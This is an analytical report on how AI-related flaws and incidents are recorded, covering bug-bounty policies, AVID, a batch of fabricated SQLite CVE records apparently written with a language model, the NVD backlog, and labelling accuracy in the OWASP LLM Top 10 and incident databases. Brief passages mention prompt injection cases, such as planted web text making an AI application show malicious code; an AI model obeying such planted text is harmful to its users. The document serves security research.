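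These policies determine which reports a company will consider, but not which flaws get a CVE record. A company may pay for a report, repair its server and publish nothing. Conversely, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it patched one that let attackers run code through prompt injection and published an advisory. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, so some of the exclusions may no longer apply.

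The researchers compared the policies with recorded harm by linking 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, to 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of all the companies accepted reports of such problems. Vulnerability records alone would therefore show little of the harm that reaches the news.

The mismatch does not prove that companies are ignoring the most common harms. The incident database relies on press reports, so it probably misses many data leaks that companies fixed quietly. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, also directed AI complaints to a separate, unpaid channel.

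### AVID as an alternative

AVID is not limited to security, so it can include many problems that fall outside CVE. A bias from the training data, for example, can have an entry even if no attacker could exploit it. According to Zafran, AVID also classifies failures by the stage of development at which they occur. Its format would suit jailbreaks too. One vulnerability entry could describe the method, and separate reports could document tests on different models, so nobody would have to decide whether each model was a faulty product.

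The database is still too small to show which flaws are common or which models are safer. In March 2026 it held 40 vulnerabilities, about as many as the 41 model-dependent flaws that Ma and colleagues found in the ordinary databases.

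## False and unverified vulnerability records

The CVE Program can publish a record of a flaw that nobody has reproduced. In late July 2026, records of invented flaws in SQLite, a database program built into phones, web browsers and much other software, reached the NVD and several national cybersecurity centres before MITRE rejected them.

### From a report to a scanner's alarm

If a package's developers are not a numbering authority, someone with no connection to the project can report a flaw through MITRE's public form. MITRE asks the submitter to name the affected product, categorise the flaw and express "a good-faith belief" that it is valid and new. Before publishing, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence that the flaw exists.

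The NVD copies each new record within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). If NIST's analysts enrich the record, they work from its description, its references and any other public information they can find. The NVD "does not actively perform vulnerability testing" and relies on vendors, researchers and coordinators for its facts. Other databases and national centres also copy the record. A company's scanner raises an alert if a record matches software the company has installed.

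| Stage | Who acts | Must anyone reproduce the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The finder | No, a good-faith belief is enough for MITRE's form |
| Assignment and publication | The product's maker, MITRE or another authority | No, though a maker usually has the means to |
| Enrichment | NIST, CISA | No |
| Copying | OSV, national centres, Linux distributors | No, but Fedora's package maintainers must check that a flaw affects their package before they update it |
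| Scanning | The company's software | No, the scanner matches names and versions |

### The SQLite records

The false records cited advisories from one newly created GitHub account. The account had posted 55 advisories about SQLite, the image library libraw and the audio library ESP32-audioI2S. Many of the SQLite advisories described a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. This flaw can crash the program or let an attacker run code.

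MITRE published the first SQLite records on 27 July. The next morning Red Hat, which distributes Linux, opened a ticket, *Bug 2507902* (Nair, 2026), about one of them for Fedora, a related version of Linux. Less than five hours later, the Fedora maintainer Petr Khartskhaev concluded that this record and a second one were "completely bogus".

Richard Hipp, who leads SQLite's development, heard about the vulnerability records (CVEs) against SQLite on 29 July, when security analysts began to email him. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) wrote that there were many dozens of them and that a random sample had turned up no valid ones. The Linux company SUSE told him that it had run many of them through Anthropic's model Claude, which labelled them "fabricated".

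Hipp complained that MITRE accepts a record from anybody without validation but requires a lot of validation to remove one. The written procedures partly support his complaint. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, whoever disputes a record must document the reasons and should supply evidence. The numbering authority then has five business days to decide.

Hipp says MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers, but according to the NVD's description of the process, the authority must make a reasonable effort to inform a program's maintainer. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026), a copy of one false record with its history, shows that MITRE had time to do so, because it reserved the identifier on 7 June, seven weeks before publication.

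MITRE rejected the records on 31 July. Hipp credits pressure from other organisations, since in his experience MITRE ignores what SQLite's developers say. The Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith told a security mailing list the same day that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that authorities that assign numbers to flaws in other people's code mostly work on "the honor system". They often lack the money, the software or the technical details to check a report themselves.

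### How JFrog tested six of the records

The security company JFrog carried out the most detailed public check, described in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026). Its researchers compared each claim with the source code of SQLite versions 3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3, and built the official releases in isolated containers. They then ran the database commands that each advisory offered as proof, using AddressSanitizer, a tool that can detect misuse of memory even if the program does not crash. Finally, they compared the product and version data in different databases.

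| Record | Severity | What JFrog found in the code | Result of the advisory's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The named function did not exist in 3.41.0 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The supposed fix in 3.51.3 did not exist, as the file had not changed | Invalid command, rejected before it ran |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | One cited line was a comment and the other an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
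| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The named function did not exist in 3.41.0 | Stopped at a data format error |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines | Stopped at a data format error |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function existed but took different inputs, and the program cleared the pointer at once | Ran normally |

If a function named in a record is missing from the cited version, the record is wrong about that version, but the flaw could still exist in another. Khartskhaev noticed that the impossible line numbers fit a newer release, 3.53.4, so the submitter had probably looked at recent code and named an old version. He therefore also read the newer code, found no use of freed memory, and could not trigger the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* reports that the company's own analysis found its products unaffected.

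Berger's argument about CVE-2026-51302 doesn't depend on the version. The function blamed for releasing memory only puts a register number back on a list for reuse, so there is no released memory to misuse. The published evidence is weakest for CVE-2026-51297. JFrog's explanation covers version 3.41.0, and the advisory's test failed before reaching the code in question, so the test provides little evidence about whether later versions are vulnerable.

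JFrog also cited the records' absence from SQLite's official vulnerability list as evidence against them. That absence is weak evidence when a record is only a few days old. SQLite warns that third parties write the CVE records about its product, and that a record may appear weeks after the developers fix a bug, without their knowledge.

The severity scores did not show that anything was wrong, because a CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone has reproduced the flaw. It is calculated from answers to set questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system. CVE-2026-51302 had a score of 9.8 in JFrog's table and 7.5 in OSV, while Red Hat first gave it 10.0 and a day later 7.6. OSV's score was calculated as if an attacker needed an account, and the 10.0 as if an attacker did not.

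### What is known about the other 49 advisories

Berger writes that a broader audit found 54 of the 55 advisories "completely fabricated" and one with a real bug but unverified details. The article gives no method or results for the 49 advisories outside the table. Its opening says only that JFrog believes they are AI-generated, with one exception. Khartskhaev's ticket documents one of the 49, CVE-2026-51298. Hipp's sample, SUSE's use of Claude and MITRE's rejection make it likely that most of the rest are also false, but the figure of 54 is JFrog's judgement, and readers cannot check it from what JFrog published.

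If MITRE rejected the whole batch and the batch included the real bug, MITRE removed a true record along with the false ones.

JFrog's claim that an AI system wrote the advisories rests partly on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and JFrog's published result came from a single file that combined all the advisories. Even if the result is correct, AI authorship is weak evidence that the reported flaws are false. At a CVE Program forum on 30 July, participants said that they used AI to draft descriptions of valid flaws. SQLite's developers had spent the spring and summer repairing real bugs that AI had found, and version 3.53.4 consisted mostly of such repairs, according to Voss, a software blogger.

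The invented functions and repair are better evidence that a language model was used, because models tend to make up plausible details like these. A careless or malicious person could also have invented them. Berger does not identify the account's owner or suggest a motive.

### Whether quick detection is reassuring

The system arguably worked. A Fedora maintainer refuted two records a day after the first ones appeared, and MITRE withdrew the batch three days later. JFrog does not report any company damaging its software by trying to fix an invented flaw.

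Copies of the records outlasted the originals. On 29 July the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL) published *NCSC-2026-0268* (2026), which wrongly said that SQLite had released updates to fix CVE-2026-51302. NCSC-NL withdrew the notice on 3 August, explaining that a language model had very probably hallucinated the flaw, but the notice's machine-readable fields still listed SQLite as affected and gave a severity of 10.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), last updated on 1 August, still described the flaw as real. CIRCL's page for CVE-2026-51304 shows that SUSE's data file still rated that flaw "important" early on 1 August. Red Hat's file of 4 August no longer gave a severity but listed four product entries as fixed.

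Spain's national cybersecurity centre, INCIBE, copied one description word for word in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), and Croatia's, CERT.hr, copied another along with its 9.8 severity score in *CVE-2026-51303*. An analyst who found the same flaw in the NVD, OSV and a national centre's list might think it was well confirmed, even though every copy traced back to the same GitHub account.

Fake flaws are also unusually easy to catch in SQLite. Its code is public, many companies depend on it, and several of them employ people who can test a claim within hours. There might be no one with both the interest and the means to check an invented flaw in a little-used package or a closed-source product. The mistakes in these advisories were also crude. Participants at the July forum said that obvious AI rubbish was becoming rarer and that wrong reports now often looked professional.

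We can't infer how many fakes remain undetected from how quickly people caught these ones. Estimating how many false records remain would require taking a random sample of published records and trying to reproduce each flaw. That would be expensive, but AI might be able to do part of the work, since Zhang and Chen's agent rebuilt old programs to test vulnerability labels.

The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* reports Berger's argument that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to write, but someone still has to read the source, build the right version and run the test to refute it. In this case, Fedora, Red Hat, SUSE, JFrog and the Dutch centre spent time on flaws that did not exist.

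### More records than NIST can enrich

CVE records for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Forecasts earlier in the year had ranged from 50,000 to about 70,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). Even if NIST matched its 2025 output, it would enrich fewer than four in ten of the CVE records published by 5 December.

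NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Under rules that took effect that month, NIST labels records that do not meet its criteria "Lowest Priority". It also moved the backlog of unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". The Next Web puts that backlog at more than 27,000 records at the end of 2025. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and users can email NIST to ask it to prioritize a particular record.

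The NVD does not test reported flaws, and its analysts' job was to describe and score them. Berger therefore gives the old system too much credit by blaming the backlog for the SQLite affair and describing NIST's analysts as a "safety net" who validated each record until February 2024. An analyst with enough time might have noticed that an advisory cited no repair in SQLite's code, but a fully staffed NVD could also have scored the fakes' severity more carefully and still passed them on.

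The backlog does more harm to records of real flaws. NIST's April announcement makes no special provision for AI software. NIST will promptly enrich the record of a flaw in PyTorch, a library for training and running models, or LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on them, only if it meets the general criteria. Suppose the accounting firm's email assistant uses LangChain, and someone reports a real flaw in LangChain through MITRE's form. One participant in SQLite's forum complained that MITRE often enters "n/a" for the affected product. If that happens here and NIST does not add the product name, a scanner that relies on the NVD cannot match the record to LangChain and will not report the flaw.

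The assistant probably also contains SQLite, because Python normally comes with it. Several of the false records listed version 3.41.0 specifically, so the same scanner could have flagged an invented flaw while missing the real one. GitHub's advisories and OSV often give exact versions for Python packages, which helps with the missing product names. But OSV also converts CVE records automatically, which is why it listed the false SQLite flaw.

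A company can partly protect itself from false records by ranking flaws according to the evidence that attackers use them, since nobody can exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. CIRCL's page for CVE-2026-51304 shows a predicted chance of exploitation of 0.34%. But a real flaw may also have little evidence of exploitation in its first days.

On 12 August NIST published 30 questions asking the public how to modernise the NVD, with responses due by 13 October. It has already begun building a system of AI agents to help with enrichment, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). This system could shorten the queue, but if the agents read only the description and references, as human analysts mostly do, they would have read the same false advisories. To do better, they would need access to the source code and, ideally, the ability to run it.

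### Proposed repairs

Some open-source projects have become numbering authorities, so they control the records about their own code. A member of SQLite's forum suggested this to Hipp, who looked at the instructions and replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." Volunteers on smaller projects have even less time for it. The arrangement also makes developers the first to judge reports against their own code.

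The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign records for flaws that their models find in other organisations' software. The pilot lasts six months. A participating company must supply reproducible evidence, notify the product's maker before disclosure and have a person validate each finding. If the maker is not a numbering authority, the company may publish a record after 72 hours unless another authority has already done so.

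Requiring reproducible evidence is much stricter than requiring a good-faith belief, as MITRE's form does, and would probably have stopped all six records that JFrog tested. But the requirement applies only to the companies in the pilot, and the SQLite advisories came from an unknown account. The 72-hour limit may also be too short for volunteers. At the July forum, CISA's Daniel Larson said that overloaded developers already struggle to validate reports within the expected time.

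Several speakers at the forum wanted every report to include a working demonstration, a test or a proposed fix. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It should catch at least the three SQLite records that cited functions or lines missing from version 3.41.0. It might not catch CVE-2026-51300, whose cited lines exist but don't do what the record describes, and a forger could get past the check by copying names from the right version.

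The forum produced no clear agreement on wider changes to the program. Gamblin argued there against calling the situation a catastrophe, because CVE exists to name flaws and only a small fraction of them need urgent action. This is a fair answer to alarm about the total number of records, but false records are a problem even for a naming system, because people who look up a name expect it to refer to a real flaw.

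The US government's response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) dates the launch to 14 July, about two weeks before the SQLite records appeared. The Treasury Department runs Gold Eagle with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its software is supposed to take in reports, validate them and remove duplicates. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

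Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about its value. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought that validating reports before they reach developers would be "real value if it is executed well". She doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts, and warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and wanted it to rebuild CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, called the concern about validation "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. That may be true of companies with good models and skilled staff, but people without them can also use MITRE's form.

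The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), written a month before the launch, objects to state clearinghouses in principle. It warns of regulatory capture and government access to companies' proprietary models, and prefers decentralised disclosure under shared norms. The SQLite case only partly supports this view. Linux distributors, a security company and the developers exposed the fake records without a central authority, but decentralised copying also spread the records and kept some in circulation after MITRE rejected them. Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a finder can bypass it and go to MITRE.

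The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute responded jointly to NIST's request. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. The SQLite case supports at least their focus on the whole system, because the false records were already official when they reached the NVD. To keep such records out, someone would have to check the evidence before MITRE publishes them, and the CVE Program would have to pay for that work or require the finder to do it.

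## How accurately records are labelled

A record of a real flaw or event can still have the wrong label. A team that searches a database by label for prompt injection will miss any prompt injection records labelled as something else, and a chart of the most common risks will count those records in the wrong category.

### Three causes of a wrong label

Some labels are wrong because the labeller made a mistake. Others are doubtful because two categories cover the same case, or because the source text omits the fact needed to choose a category.

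Lambros and Wilson's *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* sorts records into candidate categories for OWASP's list of risks. One record it discusses is a political deepfake. A deepfake video of a politician taking a bribe, for example, fits three of the categories. It is "misinformation" because its content is false, "weaponized LLM abuse" because someone made it to do damage, and "cross-modal safety bypass" because the attack uses video.

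Filing the video under data poisoning would be a mistake that a second reader could correct. Misinformation and weaponized abuse both describe it accurately, so careful readers will keep disagreeing if the scheme permits only one label. The scheme's owners therefore have to allow several labels, as Shifat's team did for its advisories, or say which category takes priority. Whether the third category fits best depends partly on whether the video's maker got past a safety filter in an AI video generator, but a news report about the election may not mention the generator. In that case, whether the maker got past a filter is best recorded as "unknown", because neither a second reader nor a clearer rule can supply the missing fact.

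Such cases are common. Deepfake video generation is the most frequent purpose of the AI systems in the MIT AI Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker. MIT's categories remove one overlap by reserving "false or misleading information" for falsehoods that an AI system produces inadvertently. The fake bribe could still count as political disinformation or as targeted manipulation, which includes humiliating images of a person.

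### Human labels in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database has no single official set of labels. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the database hosts several optional schemes, and nobody has applied any of them to all of its records. The CSET scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) classifies the likely cause by recording what a system was for, which technology it used and which technical faults may have made it fail. MIT contributes one scheme for causes and another for types of risk.

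Few incidents in the AI Incident Database have CSET labels. An early version of the labels, described on the database's *CSETv0* page, covers 100 incidents. CSET then labelled nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024 before it stopped. That is about a fifth of the 1,460 incidents the database held in mid-2026. People labelling by hand cannot easily keep up with new incidents. The AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents 1471 to 1618 in May, June and July 2026, about half as many in three months as CSET had labelled in two years.

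Two CSET annotators classified each incident separately, a reviewer checked their work, and some records went through a further random check. The AI Incident Database's description of this process does not include the annotators' rate of agreement. The database has a separate page for one annotator's labels, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, so a researcher with both sets of labels could calculate the rate.

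The sources for the first 100 incidents often lack details needed to label the incidents. In 44 cases, the annotators could not tell whether the system had caused harm or only nearly done so. They marked the intent as unclear in 24 and the severity as unclear or unknown in 16. "Unclear" may be the correct label, but it makes counting difficult. The number of incidents with actual harm is 41 if the unclear ones are left out and 85 if they are included.

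When facts are missing, GMF lets annotators mark a label as "potential", meaning they think it likely but don't know it. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports that 51% of the annotations for the first 41 incidents were "potential". The expert annotators gave each incident an average of 3.8 technical causes but only 1.2 goals. News reports usually make clear what a system was for, but much less often why it failed. A chart of GMF's failure causes would therefore mix established faults with educated guesses unless its maker excluded the "potential" annotations.

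*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a scheme for labelling AI security incidents. Three of the paper's authors used it to tag the same five incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that two people share by the number that either of them used. Agreement between the human labellers and ChatGPT was lower, at around 0.55.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) came to a different result with 300 records of how companies and governments responded to incidents. Two people and a language model followed the same instructions, and the model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. A model can get this result by adding every plausible label, even if one of them is wrong, so the higher agreement isn't necessarily evidence that the model was better. Suppose one person chooses "investigation" and "reporting",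 the other chooses "reporting" and "court action", and the model chooses all three. The two people share one label out of three, an index of 0.33, while the model shares two out of three with each of them, an index of 0.67.

### The MIT tracker's claim to match experts

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model instead of human labellers. The model reads each incident's reports and classifies the incident by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, risk domain and subdomain. According to the counts on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the MIT labels shown in the database cover 988 incidents, more than three times as many as CSET labelled.

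*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool, which sent two requests to Anthropic's model Claude for each incident. The first produced a summary, a list of harms and the risk categories. The second rated the severity of each harm from the list alone, because commentary in the original news reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that for about 20% of incidents, a severity rating differed from a person's rating by one or two points.

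According to the tracker's website, the tool's agreement with expert consensus is now "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". The published evidence is a pilot study described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers classified ten incidents separately, then settled their differences and agreed on a label for each. The team compared the labels from eight language models with these consensus labels.

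The experts agreed little with each other on severity. Their weighted kappa, a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. A model can therefore match human agreement on severity and still be unreliable.

The comparison also favours the models, because it measures each model's agreement with the consensus but the reviewers' agreement only with each other. Suppose the reviewers chose the same category for six of the ten incidents, and the consensus adopted each reviewer's choice for two of the other four. The human baseline would be 60%, but each reviewer would match the consensus on 80%. A model that matched the consensus on 70% would beat the baseline while doing worse than either reviewer.

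At first, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on EU risk levels less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they differed from the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every scheme. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the result may not carry over to others. In three of the schemes, each incident has only one label, so changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points.

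The tracker still used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, when the team published the pilot. The team plans a larger study, with some human-labelled incidents held back for testing, and will reclassify the whole database. Until then, the tracker is useful for finding incidents of a given kind, but the evidence that it matches experts comes from too few cases to support precise trends.

Mengesha and colleagues gave their language model the narrower task of matching incidents to a specific question. They report in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* that for two such questions, the model's results fell within the range of disagreement among human assessors. Deciding whether a chatbot encouraged one person's self-harm leaves less room for interpretation than rating the severity of the harm on a scale.

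### The OWASP Top 10 and its data check

OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications ranks risks mainly by expert opinion. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Their votes counted for 75% of the ranking and public records for 25%, and prompt injection again came first. OWASP notes in its report that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

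Lambros and Wilson examined how well the records support the votes. Lambros co-leads the Top 10 project and Wilson founded and leads it, so they were checking their own list. They present the analysis as exploratory and unofficial. They gathered 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. They call all 6,639 "incidents", but 6,297 (95%) are vulnerability records from CVE, GitHub and OSV. The other 342 come from AIAAIC.

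To find out how often the automatic labels were right, a reviewer checked 323 of them by hand and separately labelled 1,200 records. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply chain risks down to 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many AI systems store text for searching. Four categories were below 50%:

| Category | Precision | Why the labels went wrong |
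|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | Cases such as deepfakes also fit misinformation or weaponized abuse |
| Subversion of a model's safety training through fine-tuning | 33% | Unknown, because the estimate rests on one checked label |
| Exposure of hidden context, such as a developer's instructions | 31% | Attackers often expose the instructions in order to write a better prompt injection |
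| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | The classifier confused them with data poisoning and general data faults |

The first and third rows mainly show overlap between categories, which a better classifier would not remove. The last row looks more like ordinary error, since its categories are related but distinct.

Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct the counts for such errors. Its basic idea is a short formula:

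true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If 100 records have a label with 13% precision and 50% recall, only 13 of them are labelled correctly. Those 13 are half of all the records that should have the label, so the true count is 100 × 0.13 / 0.50 = 26.

Low precision therefore lowers the corrected count, and low recall raises it. Lambros and Wilson write in one passage that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections", which is backwards. At 13% precision, the corrected count could exceed the labelled one only if recall were below 13%. This may only be a wording error, because they explain elsewhere that misfiled records make a category look larger than it is.

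A bigger concern is that some of the corrections rest on assumptions. Nobody measured precision for the AIAAIC records, or recall on them for 16 of the 20 categories. The model starts from an average precision of 50% and an average recall of about 1%. The formula would turn ten records into about 500 using those averages. The full model treats both numbers as highly uncertain and produces wide ranges, but the rank of a category with many AIAAIC records can still depend heavily on these guesses.

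The five largest disagreements between the experts and the data were:

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank in the data | 90% interval for the data rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Poisoning of an agent's lasting memory | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Exploitation of the interface between agents and tools | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

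Across the 17 risks that could be compared, the weighted kappa between the experts' ranking and the ranking from the data was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes both zero and moderate agreement, so the experts may agree with the data no more than they would by chance, but the result is too uncertain to conclude that their views diverge from it.

Prompt injection may rank low in the data more because of companies' own rules on which reports they accept and which flaws get a CVE record than because companies defend against it well. Lambros and Wilson suggest that these defences are so good that few attacks succeed. That could explain a low rank among successful attacks, but 95% of these records are about flaws. Misinformation ranks high largely because of the AIAAIC records, some of which could equally count as weaponized abuse.

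### Whether the expert ranking is robust

Despite the weak agreement, Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is robust, because four "frontier" classifiers and a check against human labels did not change it. But these tests only relabelled records, which can change the ranking based on records but not the expert ranking, which comes from the votes of 29 practitioners. OWASP's final list would also stay close to the votes under almost any relabelling, because the votes have three times the weight.

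The tests also do not show that a better model would label the records the same way. The four classifiers were openly downloadable versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best models of August 2026. Three of them had already labelled the records earlier in the study. Their balanced accuracy, the share of records labelled correctly in each category, averaged across categories, was between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the existing classifier.

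The check against human labels is more informative. The existing classifier's ranking of the risks correlated closely (0.918) with a ranking based on 1,200 hand-labelled records. But one person, an author of the study, labelled all of those records. The reviewer first judged each record from its text, then saw the labels chosen by three language models, then made a final decision. The first judgement differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, or about 900 records, but the final decision differed in only 553. In roughly 350 records or more, then, the reviewer switched to the consensus after seeing the models' labels. Those labels may have helped the reviewer correct a mistake, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. A second reviewer who never saw the models' labels could help settle which. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that relying on one person is the study's main limitation.

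They also applied the categories to 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, but reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

Lambros and Wilson's keyword search brought in many records that had nothing to do with language models, and their study gives two accounts of how these were labelled. In one part, they write that three models could mark a record as out of scope and did so for 2,394 of the 6,639 records. In another, they write that the 2026 classifier never used this label and assigned every record to a risk.

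The most likely explanation is that they used two classifiers. Their description of the published data lists the classifier's labels separately from the three models' votes. The frontier models, three of which had voted, also recognised some out-of-scope records when tested individually, so a classifier that never did so was probably not one of them. If so, the raw counts behind the ranking include many irrelevant records, since 38% of the hand-labelled sample was out of scope. The correction for precision should remove many of them, but it depends on the same reviewer's judgements.

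Other researchers can check much of this because Lambros and Wilson published the reviewer's first and final labels along with the models' votes. They did not publish the original CVE, GitHub, OSV or AIAAIC identifiers, so doubtful labels are hard to trace to their sources. For now, the data gives little reason to move prompt injection down the list, but it also cannot confirm that the experts were right to put it first.

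### An audit of weakness types in the NVD

Many researchers and toolmakers treat the NVD's weakness types as correct. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 15,556 of these labels, all for open-source software flaws with public fixes.

The researchers' tool, CWEAgent, uses two language models from different companies. The first reads a vulnerability's description, advisory, fix and code, and chooses among 842 weakness types without seeing the NVD's label. The researchers did not train it on NVD labels, because it might have learned to repeat the errors they were looking for. If its choice differs from the NVD's label, the second model judges whether that label is still defensible.

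| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The NVD and the tool chose the same type | 7,732 | 49.7% |
| The two types overlap | 3,890 | 25.0% |
| The NVD's type is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.4% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's type | 564 | 3.6% |
| The tool was wrong and the NVD right | 2,380 | 15.3% |

Most disagreements about labels come from overlapping or imprecise categories, not from clear mistakes. Over 16% of the labels are types that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling records, often because they are too general, such as "improper input validation". These labels are seldom false, but a programmer can learn little from them about what to repair.

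The audit also covers CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim whose description mentions a "heap buffer overflow" but not whether the program read or wrote beyond its allotted memory. The NVD labelled it as a write, but the repair and the output of a memory-checking tool show that it was a read. An analyst who relied on the description had to guess, but could have found the answer in the repair, so whether a fact is missing can depend on which sources the labeller checks.

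CVE-2024-25639 is one of the AI cases. Text planted in a web document could make an AI application display malicious code in the user's browser. The organisation that issued the record correctly labelled it as cross-site scripting. The NVD later added command injection, although the attack involves no system commands. None of the record's three labels is for prompt injection, which the description gives as the attack route.

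A language model made most of these judgements, so the percentages depend on its accuracy. On 100 test cases, its judgements matched human labels 90% of the time. It flagged 84% of the wrong NVD labels, and 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Two of the researchers then read all 564 labels the model had flagged in the main study and confirmed that 434 (77%) were wrong, so the test cases were probably easier than real ones.

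The confirmed errors amount to 2.8% of the records. Adjusting for the 84% recall with the formula from the OWASP study gives 564 × 0.77 / 0.84, or about 517 wrong labels (3.3%). The real figure is probably higher, because the second model looked only at disagreements and could not catch errors that the first model shared with the NVD. Its lenient instructions also had it count the NVD's label as acceptable whenever the tool's own choice had clear support, which can be true even when the NVD's label is wrong. Nobody checked all 990 "defensible alternatives" by hand.

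Nong and colleagues report that clear errors have become more common, but the yearly rate has not risen steadily. It was 1.0% in 2017, peaked at 6.1% in 2019 and was 3.1% in 2026. Labels on critical flaws were no more accurate than labels on less serious ones, so keeping only critical flaws does not give researchers more reliable labels.

The source of a record is a better guide to how precise its label is. The tool chose exactly the same type as the NVD for 84% of records issued by Wordfence, a company that specialises in the website software WordPress, but for only 39% of those issued by Red Hat. Part of this gap arises because the two organisations handle different kinds of flaw, and website flaws have clearer categories than memory errors. For TensorFlow, a machine learning library with 390 records in the study, the tool matched the NVD on 54% of records, and the evidence contradicted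 only 1.5% of the labels. TensorFlow's labels are therefore about as imprecise as the average but less often plainly wrong.

The labelling errors would be difficult to correct automatically. The 434 confirmed errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right types, so a simple rule that replaced one type with another would fix very few.

### Disagreement over severity scores

A CVSS base score also depends on labels, which are the scorer's answers to eight set questions. One question is whether the attack needs a user to take part. In the email assistant example, the answer is debatable because the accountant asked for a summary of the inbox, but that is how people normally use the product. If the flaw exposes highly confidential data and has no other effect, it scores 7.5 ("high") if the scorer decides that no user needs to take part, and 6.5 ("medium") otherwise. A company that promptly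 repairs only high and critical flaws might leave this one open if it is scored as medium.

In an earlier study by Wunder and colleagues, 68% of participants changed their ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again, according to *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Participants had particular trouble rating how an attacker reaches the system and what access rights the attacker needs. This inconsistency helps explain how one of the false SQLite records could receive such different scores, though its scorers were also rating a flaw that did not exist.

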